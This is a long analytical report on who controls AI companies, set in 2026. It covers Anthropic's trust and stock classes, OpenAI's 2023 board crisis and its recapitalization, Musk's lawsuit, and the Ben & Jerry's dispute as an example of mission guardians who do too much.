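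Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on its nominating committee under an exemption from stock exchange rules, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Exchanges normally expect independent directors to handle nominations, but they relax the rule for a controlled company, in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies, oddly, because of the power over its board held by a trust whose purpose is independent oversight. Amodei's seat on the committee means she learns in advance which new trustees the current ones plan to appoint, and the trustees choose most of the directors who supervise her and her brother.

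Employees may also get a vote. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to let employees break ties on some corporate issues. The October prospectus limits Class E to certain matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If a dispute over a trust director went from the nominating committee to the employees, Daniela Amodei would have helped decide to send it there, after already taking a side as a founder.

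### The trust against the founders, vote by vote

Suppose the trustees decide that a director has stopped asking hard questions about safety. They want to replace her, and all seven founders object.

With four trustees in office, a majority is three. If the trustees split two to two, the director stays and the founders don't have to do anything. Filling the empty fifth seat would prevent such a tie.

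If three trustees agree, the trust votes its Class T share, the only share in that class, to remove the director. The founders' 50.1% does not count, because Class F votes only on matters put to shareholders generally and on directors other than those the trust elects. The public's votes do not count either. At this stage the founders can complain to the trustees, to employees or to the press, but they cannot change the result.

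The trust then has three directors on the board, the same number as the general vote elects. If the tie-breaking rule in the September charter also applies to the listed company, the chief executive could decide any tied vote until a fourth trust director joined. The trustees would be wise to choose a successor before removing anyone. Once the successor joined, the trust's directors would again outnumber the others by four to three, enough to win an ordinary board vote if they voted together.

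The result could be different if the director sat in the seat that needs an additional approval. The trustees might remove her and then fail to get approval for her replacement, which would leave the board with three directors they chose and three they did not. The requirement covers only one of the trustees' four seats on the seven-member board, but they need that seat filled to have a majority, so it matters who gives the approval and on what grounds.

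The other uncertainty is whether the employees would side with the founders. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders could not defeat the trust alone, but they could if they persuaded the employees to support them. Class E gives employees no share of the profits, but many would presumably care about the company's stock price anyway, and all of them work for managers whom the founders lead. Employees may also know more than any trustee about whether the director had neglected safety.

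Even if the trustees replace a director, Anthropic's behavior might not change. The new director could study the evidence and side with the founders, and the trustees would then have to decide whether to remove her too.

### Overriding the trust

Besides the override by a supermajority of shareholders, Morley and colleagues describe two ways to change the trust under its original design. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. Anthropic meant the supermajority override as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. It planned to raise the threshold as the trust gained power, because by then it would have more experience with the arrangement and the stakes would be higher.

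Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated reading of Anthropic's charter, found that from November 2025 there were two ways to override the trust. One required approval from holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock, and the other required 85% of the company's voting power. Reports that give only one of these figures are probably describing different routes or different dates. Amazon and Google held no voting shares when the debate over the override began in 2024, so they could not have helped to reach 85% then.

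Shareholders could change the trust's rights in the charter without the trustees' consent, but *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* also required the approval of at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, that is four votes. If the trust had elected three of the directors, at least two of them would have had to support limiting its power.

By September 2026 the charter had no provision that let other shareholders override the trust, according to loops. It allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. An override could still exist in the trust agreement, and loops presumes that it does. The charter defines what the Class T share can do, while the trust agreement governs the trustees and determines who votes the share and for what purpose. Shareholders who could rewrite that agreement might change who fills the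 trust's four board seats without changing the seats themselves.

If an 85% override survived the listing and is based on the general vote, no one could now use it without the founders, because all the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the votes. With the founders' support, an override would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. At a 75% threshold, it would need about half of them. Before the listing, a supermajority rule protected the trust mainly by requiring many different holders to agree. Now one Class F share would supply well over half of the votes needed at either threshold.

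The general rules of Delaware law also make it hard for the founders to take away the trust's seats on their own. A company normally changes its charter only after the board proposes the change and shareholders approve it, and a class of stock gets a separate vote on any change that would harm its special rights. Under these rules, the trust could block the change through the board, most of which it elects, or through the separate vote of Class T, all of which it owns. The founders' 50.1% would satisfy only the general shareholder vote. The charter or the trust agreement can set a special procedure that changes this, which is why the employees' role is so important. The override that Mowshowitz describes depends on employees, whereas the 2023 failsafe depended on investors.

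### If the founders leave or the trust loses its share

Class F ends once the group of seven founders has had fewer than three members for 90 days. Five founders would have to leave, and control could become very concentrated before then. If three remained, two would be a majority. The Amodei siblings, for example, could then direct 50.1% of the general vote by agreeing with each other, even if they had given away nearly all of their stock.

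When Class F disappears, ordinary shareholders will control the general vote and the three seats it fills, but the trust will still elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, although the limits on its authority over strategy suggest that the directors it elects would run the company for it.

The board will also divide into three groups of similar size (two, two and three of its seven directors), with one group elected each year to a three-year term. Many companies once used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers, since a buyer who wins the vote at one annual meeting gets only some of the seats. The Reuters report notes that most large American companies now elect every director annually. At Anthropic, staggered terms would mainly slow down someone who had bought a majority of the Class A stock, because that buyer could not fill the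 trust's seats anyway.

Staggered board terms could delay the trust in removing a director. In Delaware, shareholders can remove a director from a staggered board only for cause unless the charter makes an exception. Anthropic says the trust can generally remove the directors it elects, which suggests the company intends to keep such an exception. Without one, trustees who had lost confidence in a director might have to wait up to three years for their term to end.

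Class T has no expiry date, but Anthropic also prepared for its end, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and considered what would happen if someone not bound by the mission acquired the share. The directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. That is much weaker protection than the trust, because courts would rarely question the balance those directors struck. If the trust's four seats passed to the general vote while Class F still existed, the founders could elect the entire board.

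### What the public can read

Outsiders can check much more of this than they could in 2023. Anthropic's charter and prospectuses are public, and the prospectuses explain the five classes of stock. The October filing came with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) uses them to report that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, which adds to his influence within Class A.

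The trust agreement was still private on October 7, and the trust has no duty to make its own public filings. An agreement about investors' rights and a voting agreement were also unpublished then. The trust appears to be a party to the voting agreement, and loops notes that this agreement might oblige the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. If so, the trustees would have less freedom in filling the trust's four seats than the charter suggests.

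loops hoped that Anthropic would release the trust agreement and the voting agreement as part of the listing. The trust agreement is the more valuable of the two, because it would show whether the 2023 failsafe still exists and how many votes it takes. It could also contain rules for choosing trustees that go beyond the majority vote and advance notice described in the prospectus. An investor can learn from the charter that nobody else may vote the Class T share. To learn how someone might replace the people who vote it, she needs the agreement.

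## Whether legal power holds when staff and investors resist

A company's charter determines who may dismiss its directors and its chief executive. Scholars disagree about how much this power matters when investors and staff oppose its use.

On one view, legal power is enough to control a company. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales suggested that a founder could keep a company well behaved after it went public through limits in the charter, shares with unequal votes, or an entrenched board like a charitable foundation's. Each of these takes power from ordinary shareholders and assumes that whoever receives it can use it. The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power to replace most of a large company's board within weeks.

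On the other view, employees can quit, suppliers can withdraw and investors can withhold further funding, all without a vote. If enough of them act together, the people with legal power must either give way or keep control of a company without the people and resources it needs. OpenAI's directors faced this choice in November 2023, after they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. He later said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. He called this a governance failure of its own kind.

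### A board that nobody could outvote

Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Under its charter, it did not exist for anyone's private gain, and its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to research on safe AI, as Latsonas recounts. Altman told an interviewer in 2017 that OpenAI never wanted to make decisions for the benefit of shareholders.

By 2019 donations could not cover the cost of OpenAI's research, so it created a for-profit arm, kept it under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns at up to 100 times their investment. The cap meant little for Microsoft, the largest investor. It invested $13 billion, so a limit of 100 times would have taken effect only after it had received $1.3 trillion. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", and an agreement for one subsidiary put the nonprofit's purposes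 ahead of profits. Employees moved to the for-profit arm and received equity in it.

The nonprofit's directors controlled all of this. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director by written agreement, without warning or a formal meeting.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked for the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a research center on security and technology. Three other directors had resigned earlier. If they had stayed, the board would have had nine members, and the four who turned against Altman would have been a minority.

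These directors had more direct power than Anthropic's trustees, who can replace directors but cannot dismiss an executive. No investor could outvote them, and shareholders could not override them.

### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman, who learned of it on a video call minutes before it took effect. They also removed Brockman, who had not been at the meeting, as chairman, but wanted him to stay as president. Fan and Nguyen relay Brockman's account that the only executive who knew in advance was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The directors made her interim chief executive. Brockman resigned the same day, as did three researchers. Microsoft had little notice, and its share price fell.

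The firing came at a bad time for OpenAI's employees, because Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading a purchase of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The previous sale had valued it at $29 billion, so an employee whose shares were worth $1 million then could now hope for nearly $3 million. After the firing, outside investors began to withdraw from such purchases, and some considered marking the shares down to zero.

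By Saturday the directors were discussing Altman's return. They agreed in principle to resign, then let a deadline pass. Meanwhile, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was preparing in case the talks failed. He had Microsoft's lawyers draw up papers for a new company to house Altman's team, according to documents described in California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial defends partnership with OpenAI*.

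Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. The directors instead hired Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming site Twitch, as OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Dozens of employees announced that they were leaving.

On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. The same day more than 95% of OpenAI's employees signed a letter to the board, threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures from 700 employees, and another count is 745 from 770. The employees wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. They called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and asked for two new lead independent directors, naming Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Will Hurd, a former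 OpenAI director. Sutskever also signed and publicly apologized for his part in the firing.

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle, and on Wednesday, November 22, Altman was chief executive again. Taylor became chairman of a three-person board with Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

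OpenAI's directors kept their legal power throughout, but they ended up using it to do what the staff and Microsoft wanted. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company, Altman confirmed that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors.

### Candor, safety or a badly run dismissal

At the time, the directors said little more than that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Trial testimony later gave this explanation more support. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that Murati, in recorded testimony, described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Sutskever testified that he had thought about his concerns for about a year before acting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’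 OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Toner had already given examples in 2024, saying that Altman had not told the board about the launch of ChatGPT or his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and blamed misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

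Others have explained the firing as a dispute about safety. One source cited by Fan and Nguyen described a board split between Altman and Brockman, who favored commercialization, and Sutskever and his allies, who favored the nonprofit mission. Toner said the directors had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

However, an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, finished in March 2024, found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had caused the firing (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The review concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. The public cannot check the finding because the firm issued no written report. The two explanations overlap. If a chief executive misinforms directors about safety tests, they lose both their trust in him and their ability to judge the risk.

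The third explanation is that the directors had a defensible reason and handled the firing badly. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from them about why they acted. He said it was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", according to Courthouse News. The directors had told almost nobody in advance and had no permanent successor ready, and at least two people reportedly turned the job down over the weekend.

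Because of this, the directors seem to have lost the support even of Murati, a senior executive who shared their main complaint. She had serious doubts about Altman's honesty, and when he texted her during the crisis to ask whether things were going well or badly, she answered, "Sam this is very bad", CBS News reported. Yet her name came first on the employees' letter demanding his return.

If the board lost mainly because of poor execution, it might have won by gathering its evidence, warning Microsoft, lining up a respected successor and explaining itself to staff within hours. Such preparation would have helped much less if employees would have revolted against any decision that endangered the share sale.

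### The argument from amoral drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes the second view. Hart and Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" in a 2017 paper, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, in which they rejected Milton Friedman's argument that companies should pursue only profit. They had takeovers of listed companies in mind. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, first applied the idea to AI companies in December 2023, soon after Altman's return.

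OpenAI had no listed shares for a bidder to buy, so the chapter attributes the pressure to what it calls "superstakeholders". These are employees and suppliers who have a large stake in a company's future profits and whom the company cannot do without.

The argument is that an AI startup needs scarce researchers and computing power, but usually has too little cash to pay for them and cannot easily borrow. It therefore pays partly in equity, which changes what its employees and suppliers want. An employee who receives only a salary has reason to prefer a cautious company, because she could lose her job if a gamble fails. An employee with equity gains a great deal if the gamble succeeds, and a skilled AI developer who loses her job can soon find another. The founders designed the company's structure to guard against shareholders, and it does not stop employees and suppliers from threatening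 to leave when a mission guardian makes a decision that puts profits at risk.

At OpenAI, Microsoft was an investor, a business partner and the supplier of computing power. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off its servers. The chapter suggests that the nonprofit structure may have made the directors' position worse. They had no duty to raise profits and were far from the daily work of the business, so they may not have sensed how employees and Microsoft would react. The chapter adds that becoming a public benefit corporation would probably not have helped.

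The same reasoning applies to Anthropic. Its trust guards against pressure from ordinary shareholders, but the company pays its employees in equity and has taken very large sums from Amazon and Google, which can use whatever leverage they have as business partners without needing votes. The chapter also expresses doubt that trustees on one-year terms will come to see themselves as the company's "virtual owners", an attitude that seems to help foundations run companies well.

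The chapter considers two remedies. A company could give employees more shares if it met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents, as judged by an outside body such as Anthropic's trust. But safety is hard to measure, and such awards typically pay out after three years, while a researcher's work might contribute to a disaster much later. A company could also borrow on special terms, for example with debt that turned into shares if the founders abandoned the mission. It could then pay staff in cash instead of shares, and investors who pushed it away from its mission would dilute their own holdings. But few lenders would want such debt in the amounts an AI developer needs.

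### Where the argument may fail

The chapter states that its account of what happened inside OpenAI is necessarily speculative. It shows convincingly that employees and Microsoft had the means to defeat the board, but its explanation of their motives is weaker. The pending share sale gave employees a strong financial reason to sign. But they also wrote that the directors lacked "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees", and people who believed this might have signed even if they owned no shares. Some may have signed out of fear, since Toner said many employees worried about retaliation if they did not support Altman.

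The argument also depends on a conflict between profit and mission, and the WilmerHale review did not find one behind the firing. If the directors acted because they could not trust Altman, the employees who brought him back may have disagreed about his honesty, or thought that losing him would damage the mission as well as the business. They were not necessarily choosing money over safety.

Employees also do not always push a company toward profit. Google's staff opposed a military contract in 2018, and some of OpenAI's own employees objected to its plan for erotic chats in 2026. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit saying the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots. Giving employees a formal vote, as Anthropic has done in a few kinds of dispute, could therefore help or hurt a guardian, depending on the issue.

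A supplier's leverage also depends on how the guardian understands the mission. Campbell, a trial witness, acknowledged that OpenAI needed enormous computing power to develop commercial products but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). A laboratory that only studied safety could survive losing a cloud provider, but OpenAI had decided it needed to build the most capable systems itself, and few companies could supply the computing power for that.

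OpenAI's longer history is better evidence of drift from its mission than the five days in November 2023. The company rejected private gain in 2015, accepted capped returns in 2019 and began planning to remove the cap in 2024. Its leaders justified both changes by saying that the mission cost more than the existing structure could raise.

### What the directors lacked

Half of the OpenAI board's members were outsiders, like the independent directors of a listed company, and the board chose its own successors, like a trust. It had full legal power to fire Sam Altman, but within a week it agreed to reinstate him under pressure from staff and investors.

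The outside directors were free to act because they were independent: they did not work for Altman and had less to lose than his employees did. But their independence also left them with few allies inside the company. A director who meets only the chief executive and his deputies will find it hard to know whether the staff would accept a change, and harder to persuade them over a weekend. The directors already had the right to fire anyone, so regular contact with researchers would have helped them more than another legal right.

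The crisis is also relevant to advisory boards, although none was involved at OpenAI. The employees had no more formal authority than Axon's advisers, and both groups either resigned or threatened to. Nine advisers who left Axon may have helped to pause a drone project. The OpenAI employees who threatened to leave forced out most of a board, because the company could not have replaced them and had nothing to sell without them. Resignation gives people strong leverage only when a company urgently needs them, and few outside advisers are in that position.

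A trust or foundation is more likely to prevail when the company can keep running during the dispute. Novo Nordisk had factories, patents and drugs that people needed, and no rival had offered to hire its entire staff, so it would have kept making insulin even if some managers had objected to the new directors. OpenAI depended most on people who could move together to another laboratory within days. Microsoft's offer meant they could quit and still work with the same colleagues under the same leader.

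Microsoft made the offer partly to protect itself. Nadella testified that he wanted to reassure customers and keep Altman's team from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk's xAI. Without the offer, employees would have had to choose among many employers, and some would probably have stayed. ABC7 News carried a statement that Microsoft was instrumental in Altman's return and in choosing the new board. Microsoft later had an observer's seat on that board but gave it up over antitrust concerns.

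The offer also weakened the moral case for holding out. If the directors had refused, most of the researchers would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no say. Directors who cared only about the mission could reasonably have preferred some influence over OpenAI to complete control of what remained of it.

Anthropic's trustees might avoid such a sharp confrontation, because they can replace directors one at a time, which would probably alarm staff less than firing the chief executive. But a board that disagreed with Dario Amodei about a serious danger might eventually have to consider dismissing him. It would then face the same question as OpenAI's directors, whether its legal power would hold if staff and investors resisted. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so employees could also see within minutes how much the dispute was costing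 them.

### The 2025 recapitalization

The new OpenAI board at first kept the nonprofit's power but soon considered giving most of it up. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a PBC in which the nonprofit would hold a "significant" stake. It argued that donations and capped returns could not cover the enormous cost of building advanced AI. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that under the proposal the nonprofit would mainly distribute charitable grants and have little real control over the business.

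In February 2025, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI. Altman rejected the bid at once, but it still made it harder to argue that control of OpenAI was worth little. That mattered because a charity must receive a fair price for a valuable asset it gives up.

The attorneys general of Delaware and of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, had more power to stop the plan. Both negotiated with the company at length and, according to Latsonas, raised the possibility of blocking the change because they feared for the charitable mission. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Altman told employees that the company would still replace capped profits with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

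OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, after the attorneys general agreed not to oppose it. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new PBC. Microsoft received about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors received the remaining 47%. In an ordinary shareholder vote for directors, the other shareholders could outvote the foundation by almost three to one, but under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation alone can appoint and remove every director. The memorandum also lets a committee of the foundation halt the release of a model.

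OpenAI's investors gained a great deal from the change, which removed the cap on their returns. The earlier agreement for one subsidiary put the nonprofit's purposes ahead of profits. The PBC's directors must instead balance the two, except in decisions about safety and security, where the mission is meant to come first. A director who wanted to raise prices for hospitals, for instance, could now give weight to shareholders' earnings.

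The foundation's power over the company's directors is also less independent than it looks on paper, because many of the foundation's own directors sit on the company's board. To dismiss the company's directors for neglecting the mission, they would have to vote against themselves. Aprill thinks the settlement offers stronger protection than the earlier proposal but worries about this overlap. She told Stokel-Walker that for people on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

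OpenAI has made two exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the foundation's board in September 2026. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he can hear what its directors hear but doesn't share responsibility for their decisions.

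The events of 2023 give some support to the overlap, because directors who sit on both boards are more likely to know what the staff think and less likely to surprise an important partner. But research on foundation-owned companies, which *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews, suggests that some distance between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps the foundation judge independently. OpenAI's directors in 2023 knew too little about the business, but their successors may find it harder to oppose the company.

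The recapitalization also did not reduce the employees' leverage, which had defeated the old board. Employees now have ordinary stock with no limit on its value. The foundation could remove every director of the company, and the new directors could fire Altman, but most of the staff could still threaten to follow him.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. Two claims remained when the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk alleged that the defendants had breached a charitable trust, meaning they had misused assets given for a charitable purpose, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

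Musk wanted the court to reverse the recapitalization and remove Altman and Brockman from their positions. He also sought damages, which Bloomberg Government put at tens of billions of dollars and Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* at hundreds of billions. Shortly before the trial, he asked that any money go to OpenAI's charity. OpenAI argued that he mainly wanted to harm a competitor.

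On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who agreed and dismissed the case. She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

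The verdict rests entirely on the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also did not rule on the accusation against Microsoft, or on OpenAI's defense that Musk had acted improperly himself by trying to hire its employees for a rival business. The verdict form, shown in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), contains answers only to the questions about timing.

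Musk said he would appeal. He was right that the court had not ruled on the substance of his claims, but an appeal would be difficult because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. A jury in Fort Worth, Texas, will hear another case in March 2027, in which his companies accuse OpenAI and Apple of conspiring to monopolize the market for AI chatbots. That case does not concern the nonprofit's mission, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese news report. Apple settled in September.

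Musk lost because he sued too late, and the deadline for suing is a particular problem for anyone trying to enforce a mission against gradual drift. OpenAI moved toward an ordinary for-profit structure in steps over several years. A donor who sues after the first step may have little harm to show, but by the time the pattern is obvious, it may be too late to challenge the early steps.

### What the attorneys general added

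Musk asked a court to undo the recapitalization seven months after OpenAI had completed it. The attorneys general got their concessions beforehand, when the company still needed them not to object. Like OpenAI's employees in 2023, they were people the company could not easily proceed without. Unlike the employees, the attorneys general had no shares in OpenAI and could not leave for Microsoft.

The attorneys general also had a clearer right to intervene than Musk did. In Delaware, the attorney general can sue to make a nonprofit's directors follow its purpose, but donors generally cannot. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025 and continued to negotiate. That seems to have been a sensible choice, because Musk spent more than two years in court and won nothing, while the negotiations produced a written commitment that the foundation would choose every director.

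Public enforcement also has limits. An attorney general could not have persuaded OpenAI's researchers to stay in November 2023, and no official can easily tell from outside whether a director is asking hard enough questions about a new model. Both attorneys general allowed OpenAI to remove its profit cap and accepted boards that largely overlap. They are elected politicians with many other duties, and an AI company brings jobs and tax revenue to a state. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, said after the settlement that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", but she or a successor would first have to notice a breach and decide it was worth going to court over.

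The two attorneys general had this influence because OpenAI began as a charity. If its founders had put the same mission into an ordinary PBC in 2015, the company could have changed its structure with the approval of its board and shareholders, and neither would have had the same grounds to object.

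## Whether self-appointed guardians answer to anyone

State attorneys general supervise OpenAI's foundation, but normally no public official supervises a noncharitable trust like Anthropic's. No voter, customer or regulator had a say in choosing Anthropic's trustees, who can replace most of the company's directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, described the trust as opaque four days before Anthropic filed its preliminary prospectus.

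### Guardians who do too much

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) begins with a conflict that OpenAI and Anthropic both built into their structures. Each company takes billions of dollars from investors who want a profit, then lets people the investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up for the mission.

A company that appoints independent guardians must believe that it should serve society as a whole, that directors chosen by investors will not do so, and that a few independent people can. Fried and Reiter doubt the last of these beliefs. They call mission guardians "agents without principals". In economics, an agent acts for someone else, the principal, who can reward good work and punish bad. A guardian has no such boss. Guardians also have no financial reason to do the job well, because nobody can measure the benefit of humanity well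 enough to tie their pay to it, as a company can tie a manager's pay to profits.

Most critics conclude that guardians will do too little, because founders, investors, business partners and employees with shares will wear them down. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much. They may act on their own reading of the mission at great cost to investors, misjudge how others will respond, and leave the mission worse off than before. Fried and Reiter call this harm to both investors and the mission "double trouble", and call the risk of it "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice-cream maker where they think it first occurred.

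Fried and Reiter's second case is OpenAI. When its directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, a senior manager told them they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. Investors nearly lost everything. Altman returned, while Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the researchers most concerned about safety, eventually left to start competing companies.

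Anthropic is the only other company they know of with such a sharp conflict between guardians and investors. They exclude Novo Nordisk and Hershey because the foundation and the trust that control them depend on their dividends. They exclude Patagonia and Bosch because neither has outside investors to harm.

Fried and Reiter recommend that any company appointing guardians include what they call a "kill switch", like the one that lets a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. They do not claim that guardians always fail, but they warn regulators not to expect much from guardians at one or two companies, since competitors will take up whatever profitable work those companies abandon.

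### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had fallen by nearly half from their peak. Unilever, a consumer-goods group, bought the company in 2000. To get the deal, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule it on some subjects.

Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats, including one for the chief executive, whom it also appointed. Independent directors held the other nine. They elected their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove a colleague. Unilever controlled money and operations, while the board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and for the "essential integrity" of its brand. The board could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in ways it reasonably judged inconsistent with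 the brand, and it directed the company's charitable giving.

For about two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. The board later said in a lawsuit that its objections had saved a Vermont factory that the chief executive had proposed closing in 2008.

The open break came over Israel. Avi Zinger, a businessman, had made and sold the ice cream there under license since the late 1980s, including in territory Israel has occupied since 1967. Activists began pressing the board around 2014 to end sales in that territory. Zinger could not easily comply, because Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location.

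On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The company also promised to stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The chief executive had added that promise against the board's wishes, and the board publicly disowned it.

More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with or investing in companies that boycott Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and New York's fund announced it was selling $111 million of shares. Zinger sued in the United States, and other plaintiffs brought two class actions in Israel. The directors' attempt to end some of Zinger's sales helped lead to a settlement in June 2022, in which Unilever gave him the right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territory indefinitely, under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

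The board sued Unilever the next month and settled in December. Unilever agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to pay $5 million in two installments to human rights groups. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups, though Unilever could reject her choices on reasonable grounds. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked the donations and censored statements about Gaza, which Unilever denied. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation after a dispute over an audit.

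Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum then removed Mittal and two other independent directors by changing Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years they had already served. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the owner's two appointees on the board.

The former directors sued over the changes, but on August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), he held that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed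 payments on their own behalf.

Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace its foundation. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026) that the company had appointed the directors improperly, and a spokeswoman replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that the new directors' experience includes civil rights, environmental justice and free speech. They may therefore still disagree with Magnum.

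The foundation had warned in July that its operations were at risk without new money, though Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding it (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). Magnum has accused Mittal, who is suing it for defamation, of abusive and discriminatory conduct as chair (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*). Cohen was still campaigning against the owner in December (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*).

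### How well the comparison fits AI companies

Some of the damage that Fried and Reiter describe had other causes. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results that week, and Business Insider blamed rising commodity prices in its headline. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, after what Reuters called the "GSK debacle", the company's failed attempt to buy a business from the drugmaker GSK. Fried and Reiter also disclose that Fried was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the conflicts they cover.

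The harm to the mission is clear at Ben & Jerry's, because the directors had a definite aim and got the opposite, but less clear at OpenAI. WilmerHale's review found that the directors had not fired Altman over safety. Even if they had, researchers who take their concerns to a new laboratory may make OpenAI less careful without making humanity worse off. Fried and Reiter reply that both episodes ended badly whatever the directors' motives. That is a fair criticism of the directors' judgment but weaker evidence that pursuing a safety mission backfires.

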